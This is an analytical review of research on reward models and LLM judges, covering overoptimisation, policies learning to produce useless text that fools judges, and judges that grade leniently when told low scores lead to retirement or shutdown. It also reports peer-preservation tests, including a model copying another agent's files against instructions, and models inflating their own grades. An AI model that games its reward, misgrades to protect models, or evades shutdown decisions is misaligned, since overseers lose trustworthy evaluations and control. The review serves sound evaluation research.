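Suppose eight answers are equally good, but the judge gives 7.1 to the four with headings and 7.0 to the four without. The average is 7.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the answers with headings get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. Dividing by the standard deviation gives this 0.1-point bias as much effect as a large difference in quality would have in another group. If the same happens in thousands of groups, the policy learns to write headings.

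Training magnifies random errors as much as systematic ones, but random errors may favour headings in one group of answers and plain text in the next, so their effects mostly cancel out. They slow training but don't push the policy consistently in one direction.

A reward model's errors in scoring particular wordings tend to cancel out across prompts, but a policy trained repeatedly on the same prompt can learn them.

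### Overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured how far training against a reward model can go before quality falls. Because human ratings were too expensive for so many measurements, they treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of quality. They had it label 100,000 answer pairs and used 90,000 of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against a proxy and checked them with the gold model.

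They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original policy's. For best-of-n selection, it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.2 for the best of 64. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold scores followed these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

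Here α is the initial benefit of optimisation and β determines how quickly that benefit is lost. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2, which means choosing from about 150 answers. Choosing from about 22,000 answers gives d = 3 and lowers the gold score to 0.75, although the proxy's score is still rising.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing. Adding a KL divergence penalty during reinforcement learning did no better than stopping training early.

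"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the fall in gold scores mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy's scores can't explain the fall, because it would only slow the rise in gold scores.

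*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The policies' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, also rose and then fell. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic curve.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies, built on Qwen3, had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then had them select from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts.

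The highest gold score a proxy could reach grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), 500 times as much data would raise the gain by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) and log M fit almost equally well (R² of 0.992 and 0.990), and both fit far better than √M (0.803). Under either formula, each further improvement takes many times more data.

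Aouad and colleagues also repeated the test with random labelling errors, which made 33.6% of the labels disagree with the gold ranking. The peak still grew in much the same way, although the fit was looser. One would expect this if such noise partly averages out during training. The experiment didn't include a consistent bias, such as labellers always overrating long answers. The team also tested only selection and a mathematical approximation to reinforcement learning, without training a policy.

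### Whether benchmark scores predict results in use

Malik and colleagues tested whether a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 predicts how useful the model is. To test selection, they used an early 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3 to write 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests, including maths, coding and factual questions. Each of 113 reward models then picked the answer it scored highest. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the average results of the answers they picked.

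That correlation is strong, but the 113 models ranged widely in quality, which tends to raise a correlation. Among the few best models, a lead of one or two points on the benchmark may predict very little. Of the benchmark's subjects, factuality scores predicted the results best. Focus and ties were weaker predictors, probably because none of the seven tests measures those skills.

The result was different when Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The weakest reward models gave the smallest gains, but reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similar averages, close to the 60.3 of a Tulu model that its developers had trained directly on preference pairs.

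Accuracy may still matter despite the plateau. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each training run, so a policy that improved and then got worse is scored at its peak. More accurate reward models might allow longer training before quality declines, as in Gao and colleagues' curves, but this comparison would not show it.

Some reward models with high benchmark scores did much worse than the plateau. The largest losses came when the reward model and the policy had different lineages. For example, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct did poorly at training the Tulu policy, even though both come from the same Llama 3.1 base model and differ only in later training. Results also dropped when the reward model had learned only from Skywork's preference data and the policy trained on Tulu's prompts. Weakening the KL penalty did not eliminate these losses.

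One possible reason is that a reward model from another lineage is less reliable on the policy's style of writing, although this sensitivity to style was weak on average in Fein and colleagues' tests. The policy's initial style can't fully explain the losses, because the same Tulu model also wrote the answers for the selection test. The losses may begin when training moves the policy towards answers that the reward model hasn't learned to grade.

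The size of the scores could also matter. Selection uses only the ranking, but training with a KL penalty also responds to the gaps between scores. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal end point of training is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score/β)

Suppose two answers start out equally likely and β is 1. Training against a reward model that scores them 1 point apart raises the better one's probability to 73%, while a 3-point gap raises it to 95%. Both reward models rank the answers the same way, so they would get the same benchmark score. Malik and colleagues cite earlier work in which the spread of a reward model's scores affected training even after accounting for accuracy.

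### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Developers who find a policy's answers too long may subtract a length penalty from the reward. In the 2024 study of direct preference training, a length correction did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows another possible outcome. Some of the team also worked on removing the length direction from reward models.

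They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters using GRPO, with Skywork's Llama-based reward model as the judge. The reward was

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and four training runs for each value. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy also began to express more confidence. Its accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, and stayed the same on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so training against the reward model alone was not responsible.

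A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the length and confidence of the original policy's answers are normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation is −0.5, because hedging takes extra words. If β is 1, the ideal end point of training shifts each feature's average by its own weight in the reward minus half the other feature's weight.

| Weight on length | Weight on confidence | Change in length | Change in confidence |
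|---|---|---|---|
| +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.3 | 0 |
| 0 | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| −0.4 | +0.2 | −0.5 | +0.4 |
| −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | +0.2 |

In the first row, the reward for length hides the reward for confidence, because longer answers contain more hedges. Removing the reward for length exposes the bias toward confidence, and penalizing length increases confidence further.

In the last row, confidence rises although the length penalty doesn't reward it directly. With λ = 8, deleting a ten-token hedge reduces the penalty by 0.8 points, however the reward model scores hedging. The penalty could also lower accuracy, since a shorter answer leaves less room to work towards the right fact. The experiment therefore shows that the length penalty caused overconfidence, but not how much of it came from the reward model's own preference for confident answers. Fein and colleagues' hedging test showed that this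 preference exists. Repeating the training with a reward model that lacks it would separate the two causes.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that tests on a fixed set of answers cannot detect the problem. A typical correction estimates how strongly the score depends on length in a test set and subtracts that amount, so the corrected score necessarily shows no dependence on length in that set. Training then leads the policy to produce different answers, in which length, confidence and quality may be related in other ways. A correction that works can therefore get the same test results as one that shifts the bias to another feature or one that goes too far and lowers quality, even if the true quality of every test answer is known.

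To tell these outcomes apart, they recommend applying the corrected reward to at least two starting models, through best-of-N or training, and then reporting any change in length, confidence and agreement with the user, along with accuracy. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with the evidence needed to confirm it had worked.

### Training against judges that write their verdicts

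In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies against chat-model judges. (They are not the Liu and colleagues who built RM-Bench.) Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that reasons before answering. It scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9, and the team fine-tuned Qwen3 models on these scores to act as judges. Some judges gave only a score, while others were also trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and reasoned before scoring.

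The policies were three chat models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, each trained with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. gpt-oss-120b then graded their answers to 1,000 new prompts. The table's middle column shows each judge's chance-corrected agreement with gpt-oss-120b on existing answers, where 100 is perfect agreement.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policies' final marks from gpt-oss-120b |
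|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with criteria for each prompt | 89.7 | Low |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning, trained on marks only | 85.1 | Low |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

A judge's agreement with the gold standard on existing answers did not predict the result of training with that judge. The 14-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold standard slightly more often than the small reasoning judge, but only training with the small judge produced policies that gpt-oss-120b rated highly. The two versions of the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge differed by less than one point in agreement, but training with them had opposite results.

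Policies trained against a judge that did not reason eventually got close to the maximum score from that judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it. A KL penalty did not prevent it either, at any of the four strengths tried with the largest judge. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern with scalar reward models.

When policies were trained with the reasoning judges that had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, gpt-oss-120b's marks for their answers kept rising, fastest after about 700 to 1,000 steps. But in more than 100 examples that the team read from one Llama policy, the model no longer did what users had asked. It had learned to write useless text that both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b marked highly. The grading instructions already required very low marks for answers designed to win high ones, and stricter instructions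 did not help gpt-oss-120b detect the problem.

Liu and colleagues describe the reasoning judges as more effective, which is true if the goal is a high mark from gpt-oss-120b. But those judges had learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and had probably copied its weaknesses too. A policy that exploits the judges will then also fool gpt-oss-120b, so the high marks are weak evidence of quality. Policies also learned to exploit the reasoning judges trained only on marks, but those policies did not fool gpt-oss-120b, which supports this explanation.

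GPT-4.1, the judge for the Arena-Hard benchmark, showed the same weakness as gpt-oss-120b and its imitators. The same Llama policy scored 89.6% on the benchmark for creative writing, compared with 92.4% for OpenAI's much stronger o3. Scores are relative to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which counts as 50%. On difficult questions about subjects such as software and maths, the policy scored only 39.1%, but another Llama policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compares answers in pairs, scored 86.2%, almost level with o3's 86.8%. The Qwen policies did not do as well on the benchmark.

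This result also shows a limit of the overoptimisation curves, which decline only if the gold standard gives bad answers low scores. Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their curves might fail once policies could manipulate the judge, though they thought the models of the time were too weak to do so. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the gold score rose while the answers became useless.

Nearly all of these judges were fine-tuned, so the results don't apply directly to prompted judges. One test used an ordinary prompted judge, the original Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched on. The scores it gave the policies rose quickly during training, but the scores gpt-oss-120b gave them rose only a little. Both scalar reward models and prompted judges can give high scores to answers without merit.

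No published study seems to have trained the same policy against a scalar reward model and a prompted judge under equal conditions. One obstacle is the amount of computation judges can require. Liu and colleagues needed as many processors to run a reasoning judge as to train the policy, and pairwise judging took about six times as long as scoring answers separately.

The closest substitute for a scalar reward model in their study is a judge that doesn't reason. For the reward, the team averaged all possible marks, weighted by the probability the judge gave each, instead of taking the most likely mark. If the judge assigns 20% to a mark of 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8, the reward is 7.1. Like a scalar reward model, this judge computes a finely graded number without writing anything first, and policies trained against either one fail in much the same way. How a judge reaches its score may therefore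 matter more than whether it is a chat model.

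## Testing whether errors are aimed at an outcome

A judge that passes too many unsafe answers may be guessing, or a confident tone may sway it. Its verdicts may also depend on how a failing grade would affect the graded model, which would be targeted misgrading. All three can produce the same accuracy score, but their results would differ when a researcher changes one factor at a time.

| Change | Noise | Bias | Targeted misgrading |
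|---|---|---|---|
| Same input again | Some verdicts change, in both directions | The same tilt returns | The same tilt returns |
| Different judge | Mostly different mistakes | Often the same mistakes, if the training was similar | The same mistakes only if the other judge favours the same party |
| Surface feature removed | No overall shift | The tilt shrinks | The tilt remains |
| Only the beneficiary changes | No overall shift | No shift beyond the effect of any added text | The tilt follows the beneficiary |

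The first row describes prompted judges. For a scalar reward model, rewording the answer takes the place of a rerun.

To distinguish bias from targeted misgrading, a researcher has to keep the answers the same and change only what the verdict leads to. Removing a feature from the answers is not enough. Suppose a judge overrates one developer's answers, which tend to have headings. If the preference disappears when a researcher strips the headings, it was a formatting bias. If it remains, the judge may favour the developer, or it may be reacting to some other feature of the developer's style. Ordinary benchmarks can't separate these explanations either, because their pairs vary the answers but rarely the consequences of the verdict. In JudgeBench, both answers to a question come from the same model, so neither verdict helps a rival. On a leaderboard, each verdict helps one developer over another,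 but the answers differ as well.

### A test with a neutral control

A researcher can have a prompted judge grade a set of answers with the ordinary instruction, then again with an added statement that low-scoring models will be retired. A control version instead adds a statement of similar length with no consequence, such as that the results will be archived.

The control is necessary because almost any edit to the instruction changes some verdicts. When Yagubyan reworded the grading prompt without changing its meaning, the judge's majority choice flipped in 5 of 20 cases. *JudgeSense* (2026) compared two wordings of the same instruction across 25 judges. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, even after allowing for how often each judge disagreed with itself on identical input. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) uses a similar design to study the effect of earlier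 scores. One condition only presents the answer as a revision, and another adds the full information about earlier scores, so the effect of the framing can be subtracted.

Suppose a team tests the two statements on separate batches of answers, so each statement needs its own baseline. This gives four cells, with 1,000 answers in each.

| Added statement | Pass rate without it | Pass rate with it | Change |
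|---|---|---|---|
| Low scores lead to retirement | 50% | 58% | +8 points |
| Neutral | 50% | 52% | +2 points |

The consequence itself seems to account for 8 − 2 = 6 points. If the cells are independent, the variances of the four pass rates add up, and the standard error of the net change is

√(4 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.032, or 3.2 points

The 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 12.2 points, so the result is inconclusive.

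Using the same 1,000 answers in every cell makes the test much more precise, because only changed verdicts then add to the uncertainty. Suppose the retirement statement turns 100 fails into passes and 20 passes into fails, while the neutral one turns 40 fails into passes and 20 passes into fails. The pass rate rises by 8 points with the retirement statement and 2 points with the neutral one, so the difference is still 6 points. If the two sets of changes are unrelated, the standard error of that difference is about √(120 + 60) / 1,000, or 1.3 points, and the interval runs from 3.4 to 8.6 points.

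A clear effect of 6 points would still not show that the judge is protecting the graded model. The judge may require stronger evidence before failing anything when the stakes are high, which a developer might want. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) raises the related question of whether incentives in prompts change a model's ability or only its decision threshold. A researcher can use answers of known quality to check whether good and bad answers both pass more often. The researcher also needs a reversed statement, in which a high score leads to retirement, to distinguish protection of the graded model from general leniency.

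Lukassen and colleagues point out that when a judge nearly always repeats its verdicts, even a handful of changed verdicts is statistically significant. They therefore count an effect as a bias only if it changes more than 5 verdicts in 100 beyond those expected by chance.

### Verdicts that shift with stated consequences

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) ran the closest published version of this test in *Context Over Content*. They had Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a smaller DeepSeek-R1 model label 1,520 fixed answers as safe or unsafe. The answers ranged from harmless to openly dangerous, with a subtly harmful group in between. Each judge graded them with no added statement and with each of three statements: that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be permanently withdrawn, or that high-scoring models would be deployed to millions of users.

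When the statement mentioned deployment, the R1 judge's share of "unsafe" verdicts fell from 33.1% to 23.3% on subtly harmful answers to prompts from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. This was the largest shift among 72 results, and R1 was the only judge that sampled its verdicts at a temperature above 0, so chance probably contributed.

The overall pattern is weaker than the paper suggests. Gupta and colleagues report average shifts of −2.2 to −3.5 points for their nine combinations of judge and statement, over HarmBench and a second set of prompts, WildGuard. Averaging their detailed results gives −0.3 to −2.6 points. All nine remain negative, but the leniency comes mainly from one dataset:

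| Dataset | Results with fewer "unsafe" verdicts | No change | More "unsafe" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| WildGuard | 16 | 7 | 13 |

The study has no neutral control, so the added text itself could explain shifts of this size. All three statements mention safety, whereas the baseline prompt only calls the judge a helpful assistant. Telling a judge that it is part of a safety evaluation may make it apply "unsafe" more narrowly and stop using the label for answers that are merely poor, which would be instruction-following. The judges' threshold also seems to have moved for harmless answers. With the retraining statement, Qwen flagged 32.7% of the subtly harmful HarmBench answers, down from 38.7%, but it also wrongly flagged fewer harmless ones, 7.3% instead of 10.0%.

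Gupta and colleagues expected the deployment statement to make judges stricter and call the opposite result a paradox. But in all three statements a high score is good for the graded model, so a judge that favoured the model would be lenient each time, and so would a judge that becomes more lenient whenever the stakes are high. A statement in which a high score is bad for the model would distinguish the two.

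The results for refusals to answer ordinary MT-Bench questions are hard to reconcile with protecting the graded model. The judges often labelled these refusals unsafe even without a statement, and the statements increased the share labelled unsafe in all nine combinations, by 4 to 11 points for DeepSeek-V3. A judge protecting the model should have labelled fewer of them unsafe.

The paper also describes the leniency as hidden, because a keyword search found no mention of the consequences in any of the R1 judge's 4,560 reasoning texts. The search may have failed, since the keywords include "production" and "consequence", which one would expect to appear occasionally in thousands of discussions of harmful requests. Even a correct result would not imply concealment, because a judge's explanations can omit a cue that influenced its verdict when nothing is at stake. In *The Silent Judge* (2025),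 labels that dated an answer to 2025 or 1950 shifted GPT-4o's verdicts on creative writing by 16% towards the newer one, and the judge's explanations never mentioned the labels.

### Leniency towards other models

Some experiments give the judge a relationship with the model it grades. *Peer preservation in LLMs: a replication and deep dive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeats tests by Potter et al. (2026) in which an AI agent evaluates another agent's work at a fictional company. In one scenario, the other agent's financial results are so poor that the company's guidelines require a grade of C, which triggers that agent's shutdown. The judge also receives a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10, which summarizes how well the two agents have worked together.

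Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, favoured the other agent in their evaluations, and the effect grew with the trust score. The replication also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would be fired after a low score. The four models in this test protected the human and the AI to a similar degree. With 50 runs per condition, the test could easily miss a difference of 15 points, but the result does not suggest that AI systems are especially loyal to each other.

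Instruction-following can't explain the inflated grades, since the instructions required low ones. Role-play might explain them, because the scenario includes a valued colleague whose future is threatened, and the human writing used to train the model contains many stories in which a decent person helps. The trust score could also act as an ordinary bias, since a record of good cooperation suggests good work and may raise the grade even if nothing depends on it. A version with the same trust scores but no shutdown would measure this bias. If grades were inflated only when they had consequences, the inflation would fit the definition of targeted misgrading, whether the judge was protecting an AI or a person.

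The clearest signs of purpose in the replication came when Kimi K2.5 copied another agent's files to save it from deletion. In its reasoning, the model nearly always wrote that this broke the instructions and gave a justification. This is better evidence of an aim than a shifted average, but the task didn't involve grading.

Small changes to such scenarios can have large effects. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang presented four models with shutdown decisions. Mentioning another agent raised GPT-4o's rate of self-protection from 1% to 43% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2% to 83%. A rate measured in one scenario is therefore weak evidence of how the same model would grade in another.

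A judge could also favour text from its own model family when no consequence is stated, as with the family preference found on medical questions. *JANUS* (2026), a benchmark for slanted presentation of facts, checked for this by having Qwen3-8B and then Llama-3.1-70B rate the slant in the same text from Qwen and Llama models. If each judge gave its own family's text lower slant ratings, switching from the Qwen judge to the Llama judge should raise the measured slant more for Qwen's text than for Llama's. It rose by 0.109 for Qwen's text and by 0.081 for Llama's. The difference of about 0.03 has a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.10, so the check found no clear favouritism but doesn't rule out a small amount.

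### Grading one's own work

Developers sometimes ask an AI agent to check an action it has just taken. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes models more lenient. Ten models rated actions such as code patches for correctness or risk. In the baseline, the patch appeared in a new conversation as something supplied by the user. In the other versions, it appeared as the model's own previous reply, or the model wrote and rated it in a single reply.

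The models rated the same actions as safer and more correct when the actions appeared as their own. In one coding test, the model rated a working patch above a failing one 99% of the time in a new conversation, but only 89% of the time when it rated its patch in the reply that contained it. In another, models were five times as likely to approve insecure code when they had written it after following malicious instructions hidden in the source files. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own action.

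Most explanations of self-preference can't account for the difference between the two versions, because the patch's wording and the judge's blind spots are the same in both. Self-interest also fits poorly, since merely telling the model that it had written the patch typically changed its ratings by less than half a point out of ten. The model was lenient mainly when it had actually produced the patch earlier in the conversation, and the leniency often disappeared when another model's patch was put in the same place.

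Khullar and colleagues suggest that a chat model's earlier output acts as a commitment. The model has learned to continue conversations coherently, and calling its last action dangerous would contradict what it had already written. This may be close to role-play, with the model staying in character as an assistant that acts for good reasons. The researchers conclude that models can fail in ways that look like collusion even when they aren't scheming, so such a failure may not be decisive evidence of scheming. Moving the action to a new conversation avoids most of the problem.

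A model can also learn to inflate its own grades if training rewards inflation. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to complete a task and then grade the result from 0 to 1. The models graded themselves in both of the conditions compared here, but the reward was the grade in one and an external measure of quality in the other. On summarisation, the average grade exceeded the measured quality by about 0.92 when the grade determined the reward and by 0.55 when it did not.

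Comparing the conditions is more informative than either figure alone, because ROUGE, the measure of quality, counts word overlap with a reference summary, and even a good summary rarely scores close to 1. Part of the difference between the conditions comes from worse summaries, since Llama's ROUGE score was only about 0.05 when its grade was the reward, compared with about 0.20 under external rewards.

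In this experiment, the inflated grades clearly depended on their consequences during training. This required no stated consequence or plan, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a reward. The finished model may give everything a high grade, which would be a general bias. Having it also grade other models' summaries would show whether it inflates grades only for its own.

### How a scalar reward model could favour an outcome

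All these experiments used chat models. A conventional scalar reward model takes in only the prompt and the answer, so it receives no information about what the score will lead to. If a developer decides to retire every model that scores below 3, the scores stay the same. The reward model also has no record of having written the answer or of past cooperation with whoever wrote it.

A favoured outcome can therefore affect a reward model's scores only through the text. The model may inherit a leaning from its base model, such as the preference for "freedom" over "love". It may also learn one from skewed preference data, for instance if labellers consistently prefer answers that praise one company's products. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) warns that tampering with user feedback could lead a reward model to favour particular demographic groups or political entities, but it does not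 measure this effect. Deliberately planted flaws can also be narrow. *SAFER* (2025) flipped up to 5% of preference labels, which made reward models worse at judging safety but largely preserved their judgment of ordinary chat.

These routes make it hard to tell targeted misgrading from bias in a scalar model. If the model overrates one developer's answers, it must be responding to something in the text, such as a phrase common in those answers. Adding that phrase to a rival's answer should raise the rival's score too. Any intent would be that of the people who chose or altered the labels, and evidence of it would have to come from the training data.

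A researcher could still add a sentence about consequences to the user's prompt and score the same answer again. But the reward model would treat the sentence as part of the request and might lower the score because the answer doesn't address it. Adding a neutral sentence as a control would therefore be even more important than it is with a prompted judge.

### Why different judges make the same mistakes

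If judges from competing developers make the same mistakes, they might seem to share an aim. Two studies from 2026 measured how often prompted judges err together. Both express the result as an effective number of independent judges. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ,

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0, nine judges count as nine. With ρ = 1, they count as one, because each repeats the others' mistakes.

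Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people per item. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. On preference pairs from RewardBench, the nine were equivalent to 2.0 independent judges.

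*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. The strongest judges' errors overlapped more. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 agreed with the labels on 91% to 93% of RewardBench pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Two judges that are each wrong on 8% of pairs would both be wrong on 0.64% of pairs if their errors were independent, and on about 4.8% if their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

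Several causes can produce this overlap even if the errors aren't aimed at a common outcome. Some items are hard for every judge, although Kohli found that difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained less than half of the shortfall. The judges also seem to share a bias toward the label "contradiction". When all nine were wrong, about half of their wrong labels were "contradiction", although that was the right label for only 16.5% of items. Kim et al. (2025), cited by Kohli, compared more than 350 language models and found that on one benchmark, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Those models were answering questions rather than grading, so their shared errors couldn't have favored a graded model.

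Wrong labels may explain much of the overlap in the strongest judges' errors. Suppose 4% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, and two strong judges each misjudge 4% of pairs independently. Both will appear to be wrong on almost every mislabelled pair, so their errors will have a correlation of about 0.46 even though their real mistakes are unrelated. A weaker judge that is right on 66% of pairs would have a correlation of only about 0.09 with either of them. Hossain and colleagues measured similar averages: 0.42 between strong judges from different developers, and 0.07 between strong judges and the small open ones. They found that random label errors hardly affect the correlation, but they checked this only for the small models, which are wrong on more than a third of pairs. Reading the pairs on which all the strong judges disagree with the label would test this explanation directly.

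Neither study included scalar reward models, so they leave open whether the two kinds of judge fail on the same answers.

A low correlation doesn't rule out a shared failure either. Hossain and colleagues reversed the labels of pairs on which the judges with the strongest position bias had supported the rejected answer. The majority's verdicts became less reliable, but the correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07. Several judges could therefore favour one developer on a small set of questions without raising the overall correlation. To detect this, researchers would have to change only which developer benefits on those questions and check whether the judges' verdicts change together.
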